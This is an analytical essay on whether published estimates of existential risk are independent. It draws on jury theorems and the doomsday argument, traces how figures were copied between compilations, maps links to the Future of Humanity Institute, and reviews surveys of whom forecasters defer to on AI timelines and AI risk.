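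A follower's agreement adds some evidence if the follower tends to choose good leaders, but the amount is limited. Suppose half of all leaders are good and answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, while the rest are right 50% of the time. A leader picked at random is then right 70% of the time. Now suppose a follower adopts the views of 80% of good leaders and 40% of poor ones. If this follower agrees with a leader, the chance that the leader is right rises from 70% to 77%. If thousands of such followers each chose the same leader separately, that leader would almost certainly be good, but the chance of the leader being right still couldn't exceed 90%, because good leaders are wrong 10% of the time.

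Choosing which expert to follow on existential risk is hard because no expert has a record of correctly predicting extinction. Followers have to go by reputation, clear writing or success on other questions. If they all use the same signs, their choices are not independent, and the tenth follower of a well-regarded author adds much less evidence than the first.

Barnett proposes that one belief depends completely on another if somebody who knew how both people work could have predicted it with certainty from the other. He then has to account for cases in which the prediction is uncertain but the extra opinion is still worthless. In one, Chad rolls a die before each answer. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He disagrees with her a sixth of the time, but those disagreements have nothing to do with whether she is right. In a table of estimates,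 the equivalent would be an author who adjusts an earlier figure up or down by feel, producing variation that looks like separate judgment but isn't.

Another of Barnett's characters, Dawn, asks three reliable friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be the most accurate of the four, but her answer adds nothing for anyone who has already heard her friends'. Similarly, someone who reads all the published estimates and reports a sensible average might have the best single figure in the table, but a compiler should not list that average as another estimate alongside the figures used to calculate it.

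### Jurors who hear the same evidence

An estimator who thoroughly examines an earlier author's argument, and would have rejected it if it were weak, still relies on that author's evidence. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language review of the debate, Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view of such partial dependence with two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. A novice who hears from both experts has more reason to believe the conclusion than a novice who hears from just one. That seems right, but the book may be wrong in a way that neither expert could detect by reading it.

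Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, work out how much difference this makes. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that if every juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent given the truth, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List object that this would require each new juror to bring new evidence. Courtroom jurors all hear the same evidence, and it may mislead even someone who interprets it perfectly, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

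In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and only the evidence affects the votes. A competent juror is one who is more likely than not to interpret the evidence as an ideal observer would. Such votes are dependent. If we know that a defendant is guilty and learn that the first ten jurors voted to acquit, the evidence must be misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably vote to acquit too.

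Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. For example, suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of trials and each juror interprets it ideally 70% of the time. A single juror is right in 66% of trials, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. A very large jury is right in 90% of them. The extra jurors remove nearly all the errors of interpretation but none of those caused by misleading evidence. This limit for yes-or-no questions corresponds to the floor under the error variance of an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the fallibility of very large groups among the conclusions that rival Condorcet's.

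The limit matters more for claims that were unlikely to begin with. With the same evidence, an observer who thought guilt and innocence equally likely before the trial would be 90% confident of guilt after a unanimous "guilty" from a jury of ten million. An observer who started at 10% would end up at 50%, and one who started at 1% would end up at about 8%.

Under the model, the 10% figure that the later estimator moved to 8% could be wrong for two reasons. The earlier author may have misjudged the evidence, for instance by giving too much weight to one near miss. A careful second look could catch that, so the agreement is some reason to think that 10% is a fair interpretation of the evidence. But the list of near misses could also be incomplete, and rechecking the same list wouldn't fix that. If the evidence is misleading, a more skilled interpreter is more likely to be wrong. A juror who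 interprets evidence ideally 95% of the time would then be wrong 95% of the time, compared with 70% for a juror who does so 70% of the time.

### Dependence without contact

Estimators can depend on one another in this way without meeting or reading one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, trace the dependence to common causes, which are anything that affects more than one person's opinion. Shared evidence is one common cause, and the weather can be another. If sunshine makes jurors lenient, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is out, and therefore that another juror will acquit, even when the defendant is known to be innocent. A pandemic could similarly affect existential risk estimates by making everyone who writes that year more worried.

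A shared method has the same effect as a borrowed opinion. Barnett imagines millions of people who sex chickens by the way they strut, and one who goes by their head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time and nobody ever misapplies them. When the millions judge a chicken male and the one judges it female, an onlooker should be undecided, even though the millions may never have met. Existential risk estimates can likewise depend on one another even if the estimators avoid each other's figures. An estimate by someone who has read the earlier 10% but works from different data may be more independent of it than an estimate by someone who has never seen that figure but uses the same argument.

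Wright, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, draws a related distinction between experts who decide autonomously and experts who have different perspectives. He rejects a purported proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, partly because it equates autonomy with probabilistic independence. He still thinks autonomy and varied perspectives are valuable, because each brings in more critical viewpoints and so makes a mistaken consensus less likely.

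Dietrich and Spiekermann also show that common causes can make larger groups less accurate. They call a problem easy if the evidence and circumstances make each person more likely to be right than wrong, and hard if they make each person more likely to be wrong. For example, a team of doctors faces a hard problem when a pregnancy test gives a rare false negative. In the simplest version of their model, as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. If 80% of problems are easy, one person is right 56% of the time and a very large group 80%. If 40% are easy, one person is right 48% of the time and a very large group only 40%.

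Dietrich and Spiekermann give a reason to expect more easy problems than hard ones. People who were wrong more often than right would notice, and could do better by reversing every opinion. This is plausible for doctors diagnosing pregnancy, who later find out whether they were right. Nobody who estimates extinction risk gets this feedback, so a group of estimators could face mostly hard problems without knowing it.

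### Should people with the same good evidence agree?

Someone who defends a cluster of similar estimates can accept most of this and still object that capable people who study the same strong evidence should reach similar conclusions. Astronomers who predict the same date for an eclipse share a theory and much of their data, and nobody trusts the date less for that reason. On this view, discounting the estimates for being dependent penalises the estimators for interpreting the evidence correctly.

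This is a serious objection, and Dietrich and List's theorem supports part of it. People who interpret the evidence separately make different mistakes, so when many of them agree, they have probably interpreted it well. But under the theorem, opinions converge in the same way whether the evidence is sound or misleading, so a reader cannot tell from agreement which kind the estimators had. The objection assumes that the evidence is good. Astronomers have correctly predicted a long series of eclipses, and that record, rather than their agreement, shows that their theory and data are good enough.

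Agreement among experts also doesn't show how much evidence they have. A room of sensible people might give a 50% chance of heads both for a strange coin that nobody has ever tossed and for a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, someone who began by treating every possible bias of the untossed coin as equally likely should move to 92% for that coin and stay at 50% for the other. People agreed equally about both coins, and both answers were reasonable given the evidence, but ten tosses were enough to overturn one of them. Similarly, a table in which several authors put existential risk near 18% doesn't show whether their estimates rest on a lot of evidence or very little.

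The objection also holds only if people weighed the evidence separately. If the later ones started from an earlier figure and stayed close to it, their agreement does not even show that they interpreted the evidence well. How closely people agree can help show whether they worked separately. Fodor's figure for engineered pandemics is about 15,000 times smaller than Ord's. Even if some of that gap exists because they estimated different outcomes, evidence that leaves two informed people so far apart does not strongly support a particular number. People who weighed such evidence separately should reach very different estimates. When several of them are within a few percentage points of one another, a shared method or knowledge of one another's figures is a more likely explanation than the strength of the evidence.

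## Tracing published estimates to their sources

Shared methods and borrowed figures often show up in documents as a citation, a note that one author adapted another's model, or an input that appears in two calculations. Dates also help, because an estimate can influence only later ones. Documents can show which estimates in a table come from the same source, but not what an author had in mind when choosing a number.

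### The 2008 conference survey

The median of 19% comes from a questionnaire at the Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, held in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre that Bostrom directed, hosted the conference. Sandberg and Bostrom report answers on eight dangers. For each one, participants guessed the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. They also estimated the overall risk of extinction separately. The highest medians for extinction from a single danger were 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI and 4% for all wars together.

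The survey report doesn't include the number of people who answered. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers but noted that some people may have meant zero by them. Counting those blanks as zeros could have lowered the median.

The conference drew people from several fields, and its speakers included the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The participants' varied backgrounds make it more likely that their estimates were independent, but they also spent four days hearing the same talks and speaking with one another. The survey report doesn't give the day on which respondents answered. It also doesn't name them, so we can't tell from it whether any of them later published estimates of their own.

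The survey supplies several entries in the compilations. Beard and colleagues divided it into five numbered entries in their appendix, and Aird's sheet has at least eight rows from it, one for overall risk and seven for single dangers. The copy of the sheet with per-century figures has a column of subjective quality weights, which are 10 for the survey, 3 for Metaculus, and 1 for each of the other six converted estimates. The copy's mean of 18.2% is unweighted. The weighted mean would be 17.5%, with more than half of the total weight on the survey.

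Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the survey's figures for pandemics, not the 19%. They estimated the risk of extinction from biological weapons in three ways to judge whether spending money to prevent it is good value. Their survey model uses the medians for extinction by 2100, which were 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. They warned that these answers were probably "highly subjective and unreliable", so they built two further models from other evidence.

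One of these models starts with laboratory accidents. An earlier risk assessment put the annual chance that American research on dangerous pathogens causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range to allow for deliberate misuse and quadrupled the result to cover research in other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a number they called somewhat arbitrary. The other model extends the power laws for deaths in terrorism and war up to five billion deaths and assumes that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction.

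The results per century are 0.05–2% for the survey model, 0.00016–0.008% for the laboratory model and 0.005–0.014% for the power-law model. The top of the survey range is 250 times the top of the laboratory range and about 140 times the top of the power-law range. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie counted the lives of all future generations, preventing extinction was good value under every model. With future benefits discounted at 5% a year, it cost $1,300–52,000 per year of life saved under the survey model, within the $100,000 that rich countries often consider reasonable, but at least $190,000 under the other two. The argument that such spending compares well with ordinary health care, even for people who care mainly about the near future, therefore depends on the conference guesses.

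Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, calculated his own estimate of the risk for this century, then compared it with the survey's 19% and Rees's 50% and found it "only slightly more optimistic". His formula uses neither figure, although knowing them may have made the result seem more reasonable to him and his readers.

### How figures change when people copy them

Simpson described Rees's figure as a 50% chance of human extinction by 2100, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cited Rees for an extinction chance of about 50%. But the statement in Aird's sheet, from Rees's 2003 book, is about the survival of "our present civilization on earth", not human extinction. A reader who checked the extinction figure against either paper would seem to find it confirmed, although Rees doesn't make that claim in the quotation.

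Simpson's own estimate has also changed as others have reported it. He gave a 13% chance that humanity fails to survive the 21st century, along with an approximate rate of 0.2% a year. The copy of Aird's sheet compounds that rate over a hundred years to get 18.1%, and Beard and colleagues cite Simpson's paper for a 20% chance of not surviving the next century. Part of the difference comes from the length of the period, since only 84 years of the century remained in 2016. The calculation that Simpson reported as 13% therefore appears in the table within the 17–21% cluster.

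Aird recorded whether he had properly read each source, and for five of the eight converted rows he answered no. Those five were also in the appendix, so a mistake in the appendix could pass into his sheet unnoticed. One row for Millett and Snyder-Beattie gives the annual risk from a pandemic as between 0.0000016% and 0.008%. The lower figure matches the annual risk in their laboratory model, but the upper figure is the model's risk for a century, so it is a hundred times too high for a single year. Aird guessed that the row referred to natural pandemics, but the model concerns pandemics that begin with research.

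Aird also caught a mistake in the appendix, which states that the survey's questions about single dangers had no time frame. He doubted this after looking at the original, where Sandberg and Bostrom write that they asked about disasters before 2100.

The data file *xrisk questions*, made for the forecast search tool Metaforecast, copies Aird's rows for both Ord's total and the survey's from the sheet. It lists Ord's 1 in 6 as a question with a 17% chance of "yes" and an 83% chance of "no", the format it would use for an ordinary forecast. Someone who found this number in the search tool, the sheet and the original book would still have only one estimate.

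The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has published some figures of its own and others that match Ord's. Aird's sheet lists a 2017 estimate, from 80,000 Hours or its co-founder Ben Todd, that the chance of extinction in the next century is "probably at or above 3%". 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* describes a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction in the next 50 years as a common view and argues that it must be too low. On the forum page for *The case for reducing existential risk*, a reader quotes the organisation's data as 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, the same figures as in Ord's book. A compiler who added these as a separate estimate would be counting Ord's twice.

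### Ord's estimate for artificial intelligence

Unaligned AI contributes about 10 percentage points to Ord's total of 17%, more than all the other dangers combined. Ord has explained the 10% as the product of two probabilities. He gives a 50% chance that people develop AI more capable than humans within the century, which he considers in line with surveys of AI researchers, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future as a result.

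The surveys support only the 50%. Other authors who rely on them for the same step will share any error in it, but the effect on their final figures is limited. If the true chance of developing such AI were 100%, Ord's estimate for AI would only double, to 20%. His estimate of the chance of losing control could be off by a much larger factor. If the true chance were 2%, his figure for AI would fall to 1% and his total to about 8%.

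Suppose two authors take the chance of developing advanced AI from the same surveys but judge the chance of losing control separately. The survey figure is typically off by a factor of two, and each author's own judgment by a factor of ten. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, these errors are about 0.3 and 1. The correlation between the errors in the authors' final estimates is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 0.09/1.09, or about 0.08, so the estimates would be nearly independent despite the common source. If the authors had also taken the chance of losing control from the same arguments, the correlation could be close to 1. A citation to a shared survey is therefore weak evidence of dependence here, and it matters more where each author's view about control came from.

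Ord wrote that his numbers were meant to show "the right order of magnitude, rather than a more precise probability". An order of magnitude centred on his total of 17% runs from about 5% to 54%. His total is much closer than that to the survey's 19%, so if his numbers are only that precise, the match is partly luck or has some other cause. The totals also include different things. According to *xrisk questions*, Ord's total already allows for people taking the risks more seriously in future, and the survey question didn't specify how people would respond.

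### Denkenberger's nuclear model

Some of the dependence in the tables is explicit. In 2018 Dave Denkenberger, who works on ways to feed people after a global disaster, built a model of how much full-scale nuclear war threatens the long-term future. According to Aird's notes, the model multiplies the annual probability of nuclear war by the share of humanity's future potential that such a war would destroy. The probability comes from the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, and so depends on Hellman's count of crises. To estimate the damage, Denkenberger sent a survey to 31 researchers on global catastrophic risk and used the seven replies, including his own.

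The model gives an expected loss of about 0.29% of the future's potential per year. Anders Sandberg adapted it and got about 0.051%. The two versions share a structure, so a flaw in how the model combines probability and damage could affect both estimates, and an error in any input that Sandberg kept would affect both. A reader could still take them for separate assessments by two researchers, because Aird's sheet lists them separately and they differ by a factor of almost six.

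Denkenberger's estimate and its adaptations may share an error of scope. Beard and colleagues explain that the 2013 model covers only inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, in which one side launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A probability of nuclear war from all causes would also have to cover deliberate attacks and wars involving other countries. If Denkenberger's input leaves these out, his probability estimate is too low, and so is any adaptation that keeps it.

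Another problem is that only seven researchers replied, fewer than a quarter of those asked, and they may have had unusual views about nuclear war. One of the seven was Denkenberger himself. His reply may have been a careful judgment, but anyone who treats the survey as outside support for his model should leave it out.

These rows are also easy to misread because their units differ. Ord gives nuclear war a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120, and the 2008 survey gives it a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Denkenberger's 0.29% is an expected loss per year. If that rate continued for a century, the total expected loss would be about 25%, or 5% in Sandberg's version. Expected loss also includes futures that are damaged but not ruined, so some of the gap exists because the authors measured different things.

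### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument assumes that each of us is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If so, the roughly 100 billion people born so far are probably not a tiny fraction of the total.

The physicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that uses time instead of births. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains that Gott's version assumes only that we are observing a process at a random moment in its history. There is then a 95% chance that the moment falls between 2.5% and 97.5% of the way through, in which case the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species about 200,000 years old, those limits are about 5,100 years and 7.8 million years, the numbers in Gott's row of Aird's sheet. The remaining 5% is split equally between an earlier end and a longer future, so the chance of extinction within 5,100 years is 2.5%.

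Simpson counts births. If *r* people have been born so far, his formula for the chance that fewer than *B* more will ever be born is

*B* / (*B* + *r*).

Simpson takes *r* to be about 100 billion and assumes that 140 million people are born each year. That would add 11.8 billion births in the 84 years from 2016 to 2100, and the formula gives a risk of 10.5%. He also allows *r* to be up to three times larger or smaller, which raises the result to about 12%, close to the 13% he reports. The calculation uses no information about weapons, diseases or machines, so it would give the same risk for a peaceful world as for one on the edge of nuclear war if both had the same number of births.

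The two versions give very different chances of extinction in the next hundred years. Gott's reasoning gives 100/200,100, or 0.05%. Simpson's formula with *r* fixed at 100 billion gives 12%, about 250 times as much. They differ because the population is now very large. One year is only 0.0005% of humanity's past measured in time, but its births are 0.14% of all births so far. Authors can therefore use the same argument and reach very different figures, so a wide spread doesn't show that their arguments differ.

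Leslie and Wells rely only partly on the doomsday argument. Beard and colleagues explain that both used it to help set a prior, the probability a person starts with before considering specific evidence. Leslie then weighed particular dangers and reached a chance of extinction of 30% or more over five centuries. If the doomsday argument is wrong, Simpson's and Gott's figures have no basis, while Leslie's and Wells's would need recalculating from a different prior. Specific evidence about extinction is so thin that this could still change their estimates a lot. Bostrom's 2002 estimate of "probably at or above 25%" may belong here too, since Beard and colleagues think he began with a prior from similar arguments and adjusted it for the balance of evidence.

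One common reply to the doomsday argument is that a person is more likely to exist if the total number of people who ever live is large. This favours a large total exactly as much as the doomsday argument counts against it, so the two effects cancel. Simpson answers that a large total could come from many separate civilisations on different planets, so it need not mean a long future for ours. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, denies that people ranked by order of birth can count as a uniform random sample, and concludes that the argument has "no predictive power whatsoever".

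The people who debated the argument were in contact with one another. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, a critical paper from the 1990s, acknowledges long discussions with Leslie and lengthy responses from Leslie, Gott and Brandon Carter, who had proposed an early version of the argument. Despite these exchanges, the critics kept their objection, and Leslie, Gott and Carter continued to disagree with them.

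### Authors at the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University opened in 2005 and closed in 2024. Bostrom directed it, and Ord, Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Millett and Snyder-Beattie worked there. In the eight-row table, Ord's estimate and the 2008 survey come directly from the Institute, though some of the survey's respondents may not have worked there. MacAskill was a philosopher at the same university and had founded the charity Giving What We Can with Ord. The Institute also shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill also helped to found.

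The connections are denser among the estimates for single dangers. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, *12 Risks with infinite impact*, names Ord, Sandberg and a third Institute philosopher, Vincent Müller. Sandberg later co-wrote *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019) with Seth Baum, Armstrong, Alexey Turchin and others. Turchin's estimate of about 1% for extinction through nuclear war is in Aird's sheet, and Baum, the paper's lead author, had worked with Barrett on the 2013 nuclear model. These documents show that the authors knew one another, but not that anybody changed a number as a result.

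Gott published his estimate in 1993, Leslie in 1996, Bostrom in 2002 and Rees in 2003, all before the Institute existed, so its discussions can't have shaped their figures. But their figures could have influenced its discussions. Rees wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković launched at the 2008 conference, and some participants probably knew his fifty-fifty odds before they filled in the questionnaire. Beard and colleagues class those odds among opinions that authors gave without clear reasoning, so it is hard to tell what Rees drew on.

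The Metaculus figure comes from many users with no common employer. They had little reason to copy a published estimate, but also little incentive to be accurate. Metaculus normally rewards good predictions, but it could never reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so it asks users to answer this question in good faith.

If working together had made people's estimates similar, sources linked to the Institute should have close figures for each danger. The table below compares three such sources, using the numbers in Aird's sheet. The survey covered extinction by 2100, Ord estimated existential catastrophe by 2120, and Pamlin and Armstrong considered extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation within 100 years.

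| Danger | Survey, 2008 | Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 5% | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics or synthetic biology | 2% | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.05% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Climate change | not asked | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Supervolcanoes | not asked | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
| Asteroids | not asked | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |

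Ord and the survey give similar estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, which make up most of Ord's total, but their estimates for nuclear war differ by a factor of ten. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate for nuclear war is at most a twentieth of either, and their estimate for pandemics is also much lower. They agree closely with Ord only on asteroids, probably because both used the same good data. Astronomers have counted asteroids and calculated their orbits.

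The 0.0001% for synthetic biology could be a copying error, because Aird's sheet has the same figure for natural pandemics and he marked the report as one he had not properly read. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be only 1/200 of the survey's 2%. Beard and colleagues criticise Pamlin and Armstrong for not explaining clearly how they arrived at their probabilities, although the process included a literature review and workshops.

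### Disagreement between people who knew each other

Ord and MacAskill provide a simpler test. They had worked together for years, had access to the same arguments, and could ask each other about any step, yet Ord published an estimate of 17% for total existential risk and MacAskill gave 1%. MacAskill's estimate covered a period about 20 years shorter, but adjusting for this raises it only to 1.25%. Close contact evidently did not lead either of them to adopt the other's number.

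The gap between Ord's and MacAskill's estimates is evidence against simple copying, but their errors could still be correlated. If the true risk were 0.01%, Ord's estimate would be 1,700 times too high and MacAskill's more than 100 times too high, perhaps for a shared reason. On a logarithmic scale, their figures are 1.13 orders of magnitude apart. A gap of that size would be typical of two people who are usually wrong by a factor of ten if their errors had a correlation of 0.36, and equally typical of two people who are usually wrong by a factor of 100 if the correlation were 0.84.

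Fodor's estimates are further from Ord's. He put the risk from unaligned AI over the coming century at 0.05%, one two-hundredth of Ord's figure, although he considered only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. He asked readers not to take the numbers "very seriously". Fodor made his own estimates, but not in isolation, because Ord's book determined which dangers he examined and which figures he was responding to. Other researchers then criticised his inputs in comments on the essay, and Rohin Shah supplied higher ones. The essay and its comments are therefore not independent sources for anyone who later drew on both.

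Shah labelled his 5% estimate for one kind of AI catastrophe an independent impression, meaning that he didn't deliberately defer to other people's estimates. Aird thinks Shah later raised it to about 9%, after becoming more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI progress is sudden. Shah worked on AI safety and had read much of the same literature as the other estimators, so his estimate could still rest on the same arguments as theirs and contain an error that the whole field makes.

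Some estimates vary so much between occasions that an exact match is weak evidence of a shared source. In a 2014 interview, Armstrong put the chance that humanity does not survive AI at 33%, 40% or 50%, depending on how he framed the question, and said his number "fluctuates a lot". A year later, his report with Pamlin gave 0–10% for the next hundred years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, the same figure as Ord's, but said he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

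Random variation of this kind makes errors larger and less correlated. Rounding, by contrast, can make independent estimates look related, because people who never consulted each other arrive at the same number. Five of the nine AI rows in Aird's sheet are 5% or 10%, either exactly or, in the estimator's own words, approximately. Someone with a vague sense that a risk is serious but unlikely has few round numbers to choose from, so two authors may both give 10% only because they both rounded.

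### Regrouping the eight estimates of total risk

A compiler who knows these origins could combine related estimates before averaging. Treated as eight independent estimates, the converted figures have a mean of 18.2% and a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. As an illustration, suppose they fall into four families:

- Ord, the 2008 survey and MacAskill, who are connected through Oxford, average 12.9%.
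- Leslie, Wells and Simpson, who all use the doomsday argument, average 18.2%.
- Rees stands alone at 51.1%.
- Metaculus stands alone at 1.25%.

The mean of the four family averages is 20.9%, and its standard error is 10.7 points. The mean has barely changed, but the standard error has nearly doubled. With so few families, even that standard error is rough. The usual 95% interval for four observations would run from about −13% to 55%, which includes impossible negative probabilities.

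This calculation assumes that each family supplies one independent estimate, that the families share no errors, and that each deserves the same weight. It also treats the eight figures as answers to the same question, which they are not. Regrouping them differently changes the result:

| Grouping | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate estimates | 18.2% | 5.9 points |
| The four families above | 20.9% | 10.7 points |
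| Five groups, with MacAskill separate from Ord and the survey | 18.1% | 9.1 points |
| Three groups, with Rees added to the Oxford family | 14.0% | 6.5 points |
| Seven separate estimates, without Rees | 13.5% | 4.0 points |
| Three families, without Rees | 10.8% | 5.0 points |

Rees's estimate has a large effect on the original comparison because it is far above the rest and its weight rises from an eighth to a quarter when it forms its own family. Without it, grouping raises the standard error by only about a quarter. On a logarithmic scale, where high figures have less influence, grouping the eight estimates into four families lowers the geometric mean from 10.0% to 9.3% and raises the standard error by a little more than half. Grouping increases the uncertainty in each of these comparisons, but the size of the increase depends on Rees's estimate and the choice of scale.

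The Oxford family is also the hardest grouping to defend. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates from Ord, MacAskill and the survey are more spread out than the eight estimates as a whole, with a standard deviation of 0.68 orders of magnitude against 0.61. They would be close together if all three had been copied from a single figure. They may still share a bias, but treating them as one estimate discards whatever separate thinking went into each.

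A less drastic approach is to assume that errors within each family are moderately correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 and all errors have the same variance, the plain average of the eight estimates is as precise as the average of about 4.6 independent ones. The equivalent number is 3.2 at a correlation of 1 and 8 at a correlation of 0. These values assume that errors in different families are unrelated. They may be too high, because Simpson knew both Rees's figure and the survey's, and the survey's respondents met at the launch of a book for which Rees wrote the foreword.

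## Surveys of who the estimators are and whom they follow

Documents show that some estimators shared sources and offices, but not how much they trusted one another's opinions. Asking people whom they follow is more direct. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports answers from 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss existential risk. In October 2022, they ranked the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level.

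### Whom forum users follow

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and had written Bio Anchors, a long forecast that uses estimates of the brain's computing power to predict how much computation advanced AI would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

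Some of these people reach similar views from similar assumptions, so Clarke also grouped the answers. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors formed one group. Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation where he works, formed another, and Kokotajlo was placed in a group alone. Under this grouping, someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had consulted one source, though they may have thought they were consulting three.

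Many respondents answered "myself", which suggests more independent thinking than Clarke had expected. He wondered whether people with their own views were more eager to respond, since forum users admire independent thinking. A commenter added that even in an anonymous survey, people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no independent view, and suggested that the results show whom people *claim* to defer to.

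The line between deferring and thinking for oneself is also vague. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), the post that advertised the survey, describes someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Bio Anchors and gets a median of 2030. This person could honestly answer either "myself" or "Cotra". Either way, a mistake in the structure of Bio Anchors would affect their forecast.

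Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical of forum users, let alone of people who publish estimates. The counts may also miss indirect deference. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves defer to Cotra or others who were named often.

People who defer to Cotra on when advanced AI will arrive could still disagree widely about existential risk. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave both a date for advanced AI and a probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those who expected AI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

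### A few sources behind many opinions

Clarke ran the survey because he suspected that few of the people who state a timeline have worked one out. If so, he wrote, people may be treating one another's views as independent impressions when the community's knowledge stems from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He thought discussions of the probability of an AI catastrophe might have the same problem. Ten was only an example, and his survey didn't test that number.

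The conjecture would matter a lot if it were true. Suppose 91 people each repeat the figure of one of ten leaders, whose errors are unrelated. If the followers divide evenly among the leaders, the average of the 91 figures is worth about ten independent estimates. If 40% follow one leader and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, it is worth five. If the leaders' errors also have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, it is worth 1.7.

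Evan Gaensbauer, replying to Clarke, described a case from around 2018. More than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a capability he could no longer name. When he asked why, they said smart people they trusted believed it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen reports added little to his prediction, but following him was a good choice.

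Another commenter, who posts as Emrik, argued that people can defer without noticing. Someone who hears technical reasons for thinking advanced AI is some number of years away may believe they are responding to those reasons when they are mostly responding to the speaker. A speaker who believes a conclusion may also leave out the arguments against it. A person's ability to recite an argument is therefore weak evidence that they checked it.

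People's estimates can also depend on one another because they ignore the same outsiders. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller called this "anti-deference". If a well-known sceptic says that current methods cannot produce general AI, members of a community that doesn't take him seriously may become more confident that those methods can. Miller also listed fields that the community might neglect, such as cognitive science and the history of technology. If these fields contain useful evidence, everyone who ignores them will make errors in the same direction.

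### Estimates from inside the field

Surveys of people who work on existential risk show how much their estimates vary. In May 2021 a researcher at MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was 20% for the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and 30% for the chance of the same outcome because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted.

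The 30% depends heavily on who answered. Respondents from MIRI had a median of 70% on that question, while those who named other organisations had a median of 26%. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI. The researcher who ran the survey had publicly argued that the risk was high, and he warned that this could have influenced people who had followed the discussion.

A separate survey from about the same time reached 75 people, some of them at the same organisations, and found a median of 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Its question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, so the estimates should if anything have been higher. Only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI. The survey also offered a list of possible answers, fourteen of them below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. The two surveys'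 figures for "AI safety researchers" differ by a factor of three, so if a compiler uses only one survey, the figure readers see depends heavily on which one it is.

The 59 people at the 2026 summit gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so it also covered other causes. Some respondents said they would not count a future as disempowerment if AI systems ran it according to human values, and one put extinction itself below 10%.

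### AI researchers at large

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed a much wider population. Its *FAQ* lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two academic venues, and the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Among the 1,321 who answered a general question about the risk, the median was again 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

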